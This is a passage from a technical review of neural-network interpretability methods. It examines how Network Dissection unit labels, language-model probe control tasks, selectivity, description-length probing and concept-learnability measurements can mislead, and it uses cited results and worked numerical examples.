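Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, also lowers the number of detectors considerably. Bau and colleagues found this in an AlexNet that classified scenes slightly better than the standard version (50.5% against 50.0%). They suspect that the rescaling lets the network rotate its axes as it learns. The concepts and their masks were the same for both networks, so how easy the concepts are can't by itself explain the difference.

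### Untrained networks and other training tasks

An untrained network gives a baseline with no learned features. Bau and colleagues scored an AlexNet with random weights and also followed conv5 through training. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear at about 10,000 iterations (2.56 million images, counting repeats). The probe dataset's masks for beds and wheels did not change during training, so being easy to match was not enough for these concepts to be assigned as labels.

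The training task also affects which detectors a network learns. Among AlexNets, the one trained on the Places365 scene collection had the most unique detectors. Self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks built from unlabelled pictures or video, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors, although colours are by far the most frequent concepts in Broden. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that units come to represent the concepts a task requires. The colour result fits this hypothesis well. The many texture detectors fit it too, but units might also match textures most readily when a task doesn't require objects.

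Zhou and colleagues also compared unit labels before and after they continued training an ImageNet network on scenes. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. Two dog units came to match horses and cows, and a unit for white dogs came to match waterfalls. The probe dataset stayed the same, so the new labels must reflect the new training.

Yet in 96 of the 117 changed units, the old and new concepts looked alike: they shared a shape in 47 units, a texture in 31 and a colour in 18. The waterfall unit may still respond largely to something white, in which case neither label fully describes it, just as "bed" doesn't fully describe the unit that responds to pale horizontal surfaces.

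### Default labels at low activations

Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) labelled the rest as well. They used a clustering algorithm to sort each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they marked the pixels where the activation fell within that range. They then searched for the logical formula of up to three concepts, such as "black OR blue OR sky", whose mask had the highest IoU with those pixels.

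Many formulas for the lowest ranges combined colours, and the same few recurred across the layer. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, all five ranges got labels of this kind. They call these default labels, meaning the labels the search converges on when activations are random.

They then counted default labels in 128 units from each of two trained networks, ResNet18 with a ReLU and DenseNet161 without one. The table shows these counts beside the average scores for ResNet18.

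| Activation range | Average IoU, ResNet18 | Share of the range's pixels that lie on the formula's masks, ResNet18 | Default labels with a ReLU | Default labels without a ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% | 5% |

Without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle range. The default labels are concentrated there, which suggests that they are associated with activations near zero and not simply with the lowest activations.

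The lowest range in ResNet18 has the highest IoU and the least informative labels. Chance overlap could explain both. The formula's masks cover 54% of the pixels in that range, and the range covers 34% of the pixels in those masks. If the formula covered 54% of all pixels, the range covered 34%, and the two were unrelated, they would overlap to the same extent and have an IoU of 0.26. A union of three common colours could easily cover 54% of all pixels.

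This is the clearest example of the concern about ease, because large, frequent concepts become the labels of unrelated activations. The concern is much weaker for the highest activations. No sampled ResNet18 unit had a default label in its highest activation range, which contains the activations Network Dissection uses. Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 also excludes accidental overlap there. The formula search has no cut-off, so it always returns its best match, even if that match is poor.

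Ease may still affect the labels even without default labels. La Rosa and colleagues report that most of the labels Network Dissection gave to the last layer of ResNet18 were scenes. A scene's mask covers the whole picture, so an active pixel counts as overlap wherever it falls. The network was trained to classify scenes, so some of these units may well be real scene detectors, but the scoring rule is less strict for them than for a lamp unit, whose active pixels count as overlap only where they fall on a lamp.

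The choice of threshold also favours some categories. When La Rosa and colleagues widened the range from the top 0.5% of activations towards the top half, the share of labels that were colours rose and the share that were objects fell. They doubt that concept size is the reason, partly because colours and objects have similar average areas. This argument is weak because the similar areas presumably refer only to pictures that contain the concept, and colours are in far more pictures. Across all pictures, the eleven colours each cover 9% of the pixels on average, and hundreds of object classes cannot each cover as much.

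Their other argument is better. Ranges of equal size from the top and bottom of the scale got different mixes of labels. Neither the size of the active region nor the size of the concepts can explain this difference, so units do seem to respond to different things at different strengths.

Low activations evidently still affect the network's decisions, even though their default labels give almost no information about how. Masking the lowest activation range changed 9.7% of ResNet18's predictions, compared with 13.8% for the highest.

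### Faces, numbers and language models

Some units in untrained networks respond selectively to faces. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly permuted AlexNet's weights, which keeps their values but destroys the structure learned in training. They recorded the last convolutional layer's responses to faces and 15 other classes of picture, and still found face-selective units. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) also found such units in randomly initialised networks, and reported that these units allow an untrained network to perform face-detection tasks.

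These results complicate the use of an untrained network as a baseline. The face-selective units carry real information about faces even though the network was never trained. If a label appears in both a trained and an untrained network, it may accurately describe what the unit responds to in both, but it doesn't show that training produced the selectivity. The test also differs from Network Dissection's, since it compares responses to 16 classes of picture and doesn't require a unit to match an outline.

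Comparing how units respond to number can reveal differences between untrained and trained networks that a count of selective units would miss. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* examined units that respond selectively to the number of items in a picture. Many units in the final hidden layer did so before any training, and a third of these preferred the empty picture. But their preferences were skewed towards the smallest and largest numbers, which suggests that their activity mostly rises or falls with the number of items. After training on object classification, the network had units that peaked at particular numbers, and responses varied less.

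For language models, most of which are transformers, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reaches the conclusion in its title. It studies sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as combinations of a few features. Researchers interpret these features much as they interpret units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also examines whether the features beat random baselines.

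This is a warning for vision research, though it does not directly contradict the rotation test. A sparse autoencoder has its own parameters, so it might find regularities in the input that survive even random layers, whereas Network Dissection fits nothing to the activations.

### A baseline for each concept

The rotation test compares whole layers. A researcher can judge a single label by comparing the real unit's IoU with the scores that comparison units get for the same concept. Four rotations of a 256-unit layer provide 1,024 comparison units. In this invented example, one real unit has an IoU of 0.05 for trees, another has an IoU of 0.05 for wheels, and the comparison units score as follows.

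| | Tree | Wheel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of pixels the concept covers | 5% | 0.2% |
| Real unit's IoU | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Median IoU of comparison units | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| IoU that 1% of comparison units exceed | 0.065 | 0.010 |
| Comparison units that reach 0.050 | 60 | 0 |

Both real units pass the cut-off, but the tree unit's score is unremarkable. About 6% of the comparison units score at least 0.05 for trees, so 256 such units would include about 15 that do. None of the comparison units comes close to the wheel unit's score.

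Subtracting the overlap expected by chance wouldn't reveal this, since it lowers the tree score by only about 0.005 and the wheel score by even less. Comparison units also pick up correlations that the chance calculation leaves out, such as a general tendency to be active in the upper half of outdoor pictures.

La Rosa and colleagues describe a stricter correction called ImRoU, which subtracts the overlap expected if the active pixels were scattered at random within each picture. At full strength, it gives every scene label a score of zero, because a mask covering the whole picture contains the active pixels wherever they fall. It would therefore reject real scene detectors along with false ones.

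The wheel label could still be a lucky pick, because Network Dissection chooses the best of 1,197 concepts for each unit. Even if a real unit were no different from the 1,024 comparison units, it would outscore all of them on about one concept by chance. The comparison units should therefore be judged on their best concept too. One way is to divide each IoU by the score that 1% of comparison units exceed for that concept, which gives 0.8 for the tree unit and 5 for the wheel unit. The researcher then scores a fresh set of rotated units and records each one's highest ratio among the concepts for which it passes the 0.04 cut-off. If very few reach 5, the wheel label is unlikely to be due to chance.

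The baseline for a label's score depends on which units are used for comparison. Rotated units are random mixtures of the layer's trained units, so the baseline for trees is higher when many of those units respond to trees. A tree label can still be true of a unit that scores no higher than this baseline. If the unit also scores far above the units of an untrained network, training has probably made the layer as a whole more responsive to trees, but this unit represents them no better than a random mixture of its neighbours.

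## Control tasks from language probing, and what they show about unit labels

Researchers who study language models have used a control that keeps the network and replaces the annotations with random ones, rather than testing comparison units on the same concepts. They designed this control for trained probes, but random annotations might also help to test Network Dissection's search for the best-matching concept.

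### A trained probe can learn the task itself

ELMo, a language model from 2018, represents each word in a sentence as a vector of 1,024 numbers that depends on the word and those around it. A linear probe, a classifier trained on these vectors, can predict a word's part of speech with 97% accuracy. Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* whether such a result shows that ELMo encodes parts of speech or only that the probe has learned to assign them. If the vectors preserve everything in the sentence, a flexible enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them.

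To find out how much a trained probe can learn by itself, they paired each linguistic task with a control task that has the same inputs and the same possible answers, but random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the steps are:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
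4. Train the same kind of classifier on the same vectors to predict these tags, and measure its accuracy on held-out sentences.

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so the trained probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. This works on held-out sentences too, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

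selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their other task was dependency edge prediction, which means finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "the dog ran", "dog" depends on "ran". In the control task, each distinct word follows one of three rules, chosen at random: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last word. The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer in per cent. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

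| Trained probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real edges | Random edges | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear (bilinear for edges) | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The three trained probes are almost equally good at real tags, but those with hidden layers are much better at memorising random ones. Even the linear probe gets 71% of the random tags right. Hewitt and Liang could often raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy on real tags. In the probe with one hidden layer, shrinking that layer from 1,000 dimensions to 10 cut accuracy on random tags from 92.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training, was the most popular way to restrain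 trained probes at the time. It raised the bilinear probe's selectivity to 16.7 but did little for the probes with hidden layers.

Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may not represent parts of speech any better, and that its vectors just make it easier to identify each word.

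### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the choice between a network that encodes a property and a trained probe that learns it. They define probing as an estimate of how much information the vector R contains about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known, and H_q(T | R) is the trained probe's average loss. This loss can't be lower than H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate one gives the best estimate. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can build, however complex.

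Processing a sentence can't add information to it, so if the network also gives every sentence different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this awkward consequence of the argument. Likewise, no layer of a vision network can contain more information about beds than the photograph does. A "bed" label is therefore interesting only because it means the information is easy to get from one unit. Pimentel and colleagues call this ease of extraction and urge others to define it rigorously, but they don't attempt a definition themselves.

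They also criticise the control tasks themselves. In real English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere, so the task lacks the ambiguity that makes tagging difficult. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it almost perfectly by returning the tag the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. For both reasons, a control task is a poor match for the difficulty of the real one. Their objection that memorising is a legitimate part of knowing a language is weaker, because Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network or the trained probe had done the memorising.

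As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which keep the real tags and remove information from the vectors. They replaced each vector from the language model BERT with one from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For English, the uncertainty about the tag fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, so context contributed 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. The estimated gain was positive in five of the eleven languages and negative in the other six. A negative gain is impossible in theory, so the estimation errors must be about as large as many of the gains.

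### Counting the effort

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers one way to measure ease of extraction. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. A trained probe that predicts the tags well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to send the probe and the tags encoded with it.

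Voita and Titov calculate the code length in two ways. The variational code directly counts the bits needed to send the weights. In the online code, Alice sends the tags in growing batches, and after each batch she and the receiver both retrain the classifier on everything sent so far. The message is short if a few examples are enough to predict the rest. The table compares accuracy with the variational code length for a trained probe with two hidden layers.

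| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags (kilobits) | Code length, random tags (kilobits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

The online code gives similar results. Layer 0 shows the problem with accuracy most clearly. Its vectors identify the word but not the sentence around it, and knowing the word is enough to predict the random tags but not quite enough to predict the real ones. Selectivity is therefore negative at this layer, even though the vectors contain a lot of information about parts of speech. The code is still shorter for the real tags. In ten set-ups of the trained probe, code length always separated the real task from the control at this layer, while accuracy was higher on the control in eight.

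The variational code also removes parts of the trained probe that take more bits to describe than they save. For the probe on layer 1, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 neurons each to 55 and 35 with the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 with the random ones. Voita and Titov thus get a small trained probe automatically, while Hewitt and Liang had to search for one by hand.

A short code can still mean either that the network has organised its vectors around the concept or that the concept is simple to begin with, so description length doesn't separate the two. In another of their experiments, the code for real part-of-speech tags took 483 kilobits from layer 0 and 209 from layer 1. When they replaced all the weights above layer 0 with random ones, the layer 1 code took 273 kilobits. About three quarters of the saving therefore didn't depend on training those upper layers.

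### Control accuracy depends on the network too

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They write a trained probe's loss as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL measures how far the trained probe's predictions are from the true probabilities. A low loss can come from informative vectors or from a trained probe that fits well, so the two explanations really are different. Pimentel and colleagues could accept this equation and reply that a good fit is exactly what a researcher wants, because it makes the estimate of the information more accurate.

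Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. If a researcher measures both by loss and the randomisation is ideal, their errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the vectors. Their experiments support this much less than they claim. Across more than 10,000 settings of the trained probe, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call this high agreement because accuracy and loss versions of the same control correlated just as weakly. But with correlations this low, a probe's rank on one criterion predicts very little about its rank on the other.

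The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the vectors. This isn't true in Hewitt and Liang's control task, where the word determines its label and the vector identifies the word. A network that makes words easier to tell apart therefore makes the control task easier.

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this effect in GPT-2, another language model. They compared two ordinary trained probes with a prompting method, which leaves GPT-2 unchanged and learns artificial word vectors to place before the sentence so that the model itself outputs the tag. They ran each method on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

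| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Trained probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear trained probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods, but it should be about the same on both networks if it measured only what a method can learn by itself. The two baselines also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network (19.8, against 40.8 for the linear trained probe), which suggests that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it does barely better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns the least.

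Low selectivity is therefore ambiguous. The trained probe may have a large capacity to memorise, or the network may represent individual words very distinctly.

### From whole layers to single neurons

Researchers call a single entry of a word's vector a neuron, and it corresponds to a unit in a vision network. To find the neurons that matter for an attribute such as tense, they often train a probe to predict the attribute and use it to rank the neurons. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their weights in a linear classifier, and Durrani and colleagues refined the method in 2020. To check a ranking, researchers test how well the same kind of trained probe predicts the attribute from the top neurons alone.

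Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this test mixes up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the trained probe. To separate them, they combined two kinds of trained probe with seven rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. Three methods each supplied a ranking and its reverse, and the seventh ranking was random. Two of the methods use a trained probe, while the third, Probeless, ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, past and present tense.

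They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. In almost half, as expected, every ranking did better than the random order, which did better than every reversed ranking. In the rest, one trained probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking, at least beyond a certain number of neurons. So a bad list of neurons can look better than a good one if it is tested with a stronger probe. The probe that was usually more accurate also had lower selectivity, so part of its advantage came from memorising.

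Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked neurons to see whether BERT used them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, they moved the 50 neurons that Probeless ranked highest towards their average values for the opposite gender. BERT then predicted the same word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases, but it never did so when they set the same number of neurons to zero. Probeless was usually worse than the other rankings at helping a trained probe predict the attribute, but usually better at finding neurons that changed BERT's output in the intended way. It also picked more neurons that affected other properties of the word.

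*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) reports a similar bias. In tests on BERT, a linear classifier favoured neurons chosen by methods that use trained probes over those chosen by Probeless or by an overlap score like IoU. Randomly selected neurons also did reasonably well when there were enough of them.

Network Dissection has a version of the same problem, because it chooses a unit's label and evaluates it with the same score on the same pictures. A simple remedy is to choose the label on half of the probe dataset and report its IoU on the other half. This removes the inflation that comes from picking the highest of 1,197 concept scores, which is partly high by chance. The split matters most for concepts with only ten or twenty pictures, where a few chance overlaps can change the score a lot. But it doesn't correct for matching ease, since a concept that is easy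 to match in one half is just as easy to match in the other.

### Shuffling masks between pictures

Labelling a unit involves searching a set of concepts instead of training a probe. The search is much less flexible than a trained probe. Choosing one of 1,197 concepts takes about 10 bits, whereas the linear probe on ELMo has about 46,000 weights (1,024 for each of 45 tags). Random annotations can still show how much the search favours easy concepts.

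A researcher could build such a control by moving each picture's whole set of masks to another picture with the same kinds of annotation. Every concept keeps its area, its frequency and the shapes and positions of its masks, and the masks keep their relations to each other, so pillows still lie on beds. This breaks only the connection between the masks and what the pictures show. The researcher leaves the unit's active regions as they are, scores all the concepts again and records the best score.

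Suppose the probe dataset has four outdoor photographs, each divided into a 10-by-10 grid of squares. Sky fills the top row in two of them and the top two rows in the other two, 60 squares in all. One picture has a car at the lower left, another has one at the lower right, and each car covers four squares. Unit A is active on four squares of the top row in every picture. Unit B is active on three squares of each car and on one square of the top row in each of the two pictures with cars.

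There are nine ways to reassign the four sets of masks so that no picture keeps its own, and all nine give the same scores here.

| Unit | Best label with the real masks | Best label with shuffled masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Sky, IoU 0.267 (16 ÷ 60) | Sky, IoU 0.267 (16 ÷ 60) |
| B | Car, IoU 0.600 (6 ÷ 10) | Sky, IoU 0.030 (2 ÷ 66) |

Unit B's label depends on which car mask goes with which picture. When the masks are shuffled, its best label becomes "sky", an easy concept in this dataset, and its score falls below the 0.04 cut-off. Unit A keeps its label and score. It may respond to sky or to anything in the top row, and we can't tell which from these four pictures. Even a perfect sky detector would therefore fail this control if every picture in the dataset had sky at the top.

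In a dataset as large as Broden, chance alone is unlikely to produce a label, even after a search through 1,197 concepts, because the cut-off is at least eight times the chance score. Shuffling the masks is more useful for measuring the effects of position and setting, and the result depends on which pictures' masks are swapped.

Suppose sky appears in a quarter of the pictures and covers 8% of all pixels. A unit is active near the top of outdoor pictures, and 95% of its active pixels are on sky. Its real IoU is 0.059. Suppose also that the sky masks cover each spot near the top in 90% of the pictures with sky.

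| Masks | Share of active pixels on sky | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | 95% | 0.059 |
| Shuffled among pictures with sky | 90% | 0.056 |
| Shuffled among all pictures | 22.5% | 0.013 |

The real score is more than four times the score from the shuffle among all pictures, which makes the label look well supported. But the shuffle among pictures with sky shows that the unit would score nearly as well if it ignored the sky's outline and were active near the top of outdoor scenes. A careful researcher would report both comparisons, because the first tests whether the unit's activity is related to the presence of sky at all, and the second tests whether it follows the sky within the picture.

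To allow for the search, the researcher would repeat the shuffle perhaps 1,000 times and compare the unit's real best score with the best score from each shuffle. As with the comparison units, it would be fairer to first divide each IoU by a high score that the same concept reaches with shuffled masks. Even then, if the researcher accepts a unit when it beats 99% of the shuffles, two or three of 256 unrelated units would receive false labels by chance.

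Shuffling the masks tests whether a unit's activity follows the concept, but a random mixture of tree units, for example, could easily pass that test. Rotating the units tests whether the original unit follows the concept better than other directions in the same layer do.

### What random labels leave uncontrolled

Subtracting a control score does not remove the advantage of an easy concept. Real parts of speech have regularities, such as the many English adverbs that end in "-ly", so a trained probe can learn them from relatively few examples. The control task's random tags have no such regularities, so the advantage raises only the accuracy on the real task and remains in the difference between the two accuracies.

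For example, Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on an untrained network that uses random weights to mix each of ELMo's word vectors with those of the surrounding words. The probe's accuracy on real tags was 96.3% and its selectivity was 20.6, compared with a selectivity of 26.0 for ELMo's first layer. Most of the selectivity was therefore available from the word vectors, before the network had learned anything about context.

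The same problem affects comparisons between visual concepts. Suppose a probe predicts "striped" with 95% accuracy and "antique" with 75%, and scores 60% on control tasks with equally frequent labels for both concepts. Subtracting the control score gives selectivities of 35 and 15 points, which leaves the 20-point gap unexplained. The network may represent stripes better, or stripes may simply be easier to recognise and to annotate consistently.

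A control task for images also needs something that recurs across examples, as words do in text. If every photograph gets its own random label, accuracy on held-out photographs stays at chance however much the probe has memorised. A researcher could instead assign random labels to object classes, for example by marking a random half of ImageNet's classes "yes" and the rest "no". But a network trained on ImageNet separates these classes well, so the control task would probably be easy. As with GPT-2, a better network could then have lower selectivity.

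Control tasks remain part of the standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, recommends reporting control-task baselines, using the simplest trained probe that the question allows, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits. It also recommends testing whether the network uses the property, because accurate prediction shows only that the information is present. This advice is sound, but the survey's claim that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property" is too strong. The untrained network had a selectivity of 20.6, so regularities in the input can account for much of a probe's selectivity.

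To hold ease constant, a researcher would need to compare a concept with other real concepts that are equally easy. For a wheel unit, these might be plates, clocks and other round, compact things with similar areas and frequencies in the probe dataset. If the unit scores 0.12 for wheels and no more than 0.02 for any of the others, roundness and size can't explain its label. Area and frequency are easy to match because they can be measured directly from the masks. Learnability is harder to match because it requires measuring how well a classifier can learn each concept from its annotations, preferably without using the network being studied.

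## Measurements of how learnable the concepts are

An explanation such as "this is a bedroom because it contains a bed" seems to imply that the network learned to recognise beds before bedrooms. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* by measuring how learnable the concepts in two popular probe datasets were. They found that the typical concept was much harder to learn than the typical class it was supposed to explain.

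### How the study measured learnability

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the annotated pictures through a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and recorded the activations of its second-to-last layer. For each concept with more than ten positive pictures, they used logistic regression to fit a linear probe on these activations that estimates the probability that a picture contains the concept. They used separate validation pictures to choose how strongly to penalise large weights.

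One set of concepts came from Broden, which researchers use to explain the 365 scene classes of Places365. The study's appendix mentions only the pictures from ADE20K, one of the collections in Broden. The other set came from CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species with annotations such as wing colour and head pattern. For the classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues used the scores of the networks that the concepts were supposed to explain, rather than training new probes.

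### Normalised average precision

A trained probe ranks the test pictures by how likely they are to contain the concept. For any cut-off in this ranking, recall is the share of all pictures containing the concept that rank above the cut-off, and precision is the share of pictures above the cut-off that contain the concept. Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the cut-offs just below each picture that contains the concept.

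AP is higher for common concepts because a probe has more correct pictures to find. In 2012, Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, in *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors*, proposed a correction. If R is the recall, N_c the number of positive examples of concept c, and F the number of false alarms above the cut-off, then

precision = R × N_c ÷ (R × N_c + F)

Normalised precision replaces N_c with the same number N for every concept:

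normalised precision = R × N ÷ (R × N + F)

Suppose two trained probes each find half of their concept's pictures with 20 false alarms, but one concept has 100 pictures and the other has 10. Their precisions are 71% (50 of 70) and 20% (5 of 25), although they perform about equally well. With N = 10, both have a normalised precision of 20%.

The correction can change which of two concepts scores higher. One object detector that Hoiem and colleagues tested had an AP of 0.41 for people and 0.21 for cows, but the pictures contained 4,528 people and only 244 cows. After normalisation, cows scored higher, with 0.31 compared to 0.21 for people.

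Ramaswamy and colleagues chose N so that every concept was treated as if it were as rare as a class, which is one picture in 365 for Broden and one in 200 for CUB. A random ranking would score about 1/365 on Broden and 1/200 on CUB.

| Dataset | Median concept | Median class | Random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broden concepts, Places365 classes | 7.6% | 37.5% | about 0.3% |
| CUB concepts, CUB classes | 2.3% | 65.9% | about 0.5% |

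Normalised AP is strict for common concepts. Suppose a fifth of the bird photographs show a particular wing colour, and at some cut-off a trained probe flags all of these photographs and 5% of the others. Its precision is 83%, but its normalised precision is only 11%.

Trained probes can also have learned more than one would think from the low median for Broden, 7.6%. Elsewhere in their study, Ramaswamy and colleagues describe 32 fairly common concepts as learned reasonably well. On ADE20K, the trained probes for these concepts ranked a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it 92% of the time on average. If the outputs for the two kinds of picture follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a normalised AP of only about 12%. The gap between concepts and classes remains, since both are measured on the same scale.

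### Bathrooms and water parks

Explanations might still rely on the few concepts that are easier to learn than the class. To check this, Ramaswamy and colleagues used Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD), a 2018 method that splits a network's score for a class into a weighted sum of concept vectors and an unexplained remainder. They chose ten scene classes at random and looked at the five concepts with the largest weights for each. The table shows four of these classes, with the normalised AP of each class and concept in per cent.

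| Class | Five concepts with the largest weights |
| --- | --- |
| Bathroom (43.3) | toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1), screen door (9.6) |
| Water park (38.3) | roller coaster (73.0), hot tub (59.1), playground (44.9), ride (38.0), swimming pool (36.7) |
| Art gallery (27.4) | binder (42.6), drawing (10.8), painting (10.5), frame (2.5), sculpture (0.7) |
| Indoor store (20.4) | shanties (72.5), patty (18.5), bookcase (13.5), shelf (4.2), cup (1.3) |

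Of the 50 concepts, 36 score lower than the class they help to explain, meaning they are harder to learn. These include all five concepts for "bathroom", all five for "kitchen", and at least two for each of the other eight classes.

For "water park", three concepts are clearly easier than the class, and the other two are only slightly harder. "Ride" scores 0.3 points below the class and "swimming pool" 1.6 points below. A count of harder and easier concepts gives these small gaps the same weight as the gap for "screen door", which scores less than a quarter as much as "bathroom".

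### Does a correct explanation need learnable concepts?

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that learnability is necessary for a correct explanation, though not sufficient. They recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

The claim is too strong in this form, because a network can combine several unreliable cues into a reliable decision. Suppose half of a set of pictures show bathrooms, and a network has detectors for five fixtures. Each fixture is in 90% of the bathrooms and 10% of the other rooms, and each detector is right in 90% of the pictures, with all errors independent. If the network classifies a picture as a bathroom whenever it detects at least three fixtures, it is right 96% of the time. A trained probe for any one fixture can't exceed 90% accuracy, even if it also uses the other detectors. Every concept is therefore harder to learn than the class, but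 an explanation that lists the five fixtures is completely correct.

A network may also use a narrower or broader cue than the annotated concept. Annotators may apply "countertop" to surfaces in bathrooms, kitchens and shops, which makes the label hard to learn from a few examples. A scene network might detect only the pale counter around a washbasin, but do so very well. "Countertop" would then be an imprecise name for a cue the network does use.

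The recommended rule would also make some explanations worse, because the concepts that make sense to a person fail the test. For art galleries, it would remove drawings, paintings, frames and sculptures and leave only binders. For indoor stores, it would leave only shanties.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. If a network's activations contain no information about a concept, the network can't be using it, so an explanation that relies on that concept must be wrong. This only requires a concept to reach a minimum level of learnability, measured on the network under study, not to score higher than the class. Even "screen door" scores about 35 times as high as a random ranking.

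### Scarce examples, small objects and different features

Differences in the amount of data may explain some of the gap between concepts and classes. A concept needed only 11 positive pictures to be included in the study. Places365 has over a million training pictures (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*), or at least 2,700 per class on average. A low score for a rare concept could therefore mean either that the concept is difficult or that the probe had too few training examples.

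Having few positive pictures also makes a concept's score unreliable. Elsewhere in the study, Ramaswamy and colleagues used 60% of the pictures for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. With that split, a concept with 11 positive pictures would have only about two in the test set, and its score would depend on where those two fall in the ranking. This could affect high scores as well as low ones.

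A fairer comparison would give classes and concepts the same number of examples and the same features. For instance, a researcher could train a probe for "bathroom" on only as many positive pictures as "screen door" has. If the score for "bathroom" then fell to around 10%, the original gap would be mostly due to the amount of data.

Scarcity of examples is a poor explanation for why concepts scored far lower than species on the CUB bird dataset. CUB has about 5,900 training pictures, or roughly 30 per species. The study counts a concept only if it is predominantly present in at least ten species, so each concept had around 300 pictures, more than each species had. A likelier explanation is that the species scores came from a network trained to recognise birds, while the trained probes for the concepts used general ImageNet features.

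Ramaswamy and colleagues partly addressed this objection for scenes. They repeated the measurement with features from a network trained on Places365 and found no significant difference, so using a different network's features doesn't seem to explain the gap between Broden's concepts and the scene classes. Because the check used scene features, it provides little evidence about birds.

The study's labels also apply to whole pictures rather than pixels. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet18 averages each unit over a 7-by-7 grid of positions, so a strong response to a door handle at one position adds only 1/49 of its value to the average. Network Dissection keeps the positions separate. A small object can therefore be hard to learn from these averages even when one unit detects it well. The scores apply more directly to explanations of whole classes than to unit labels.

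### Hard concepts in explanations and easy concepts on units

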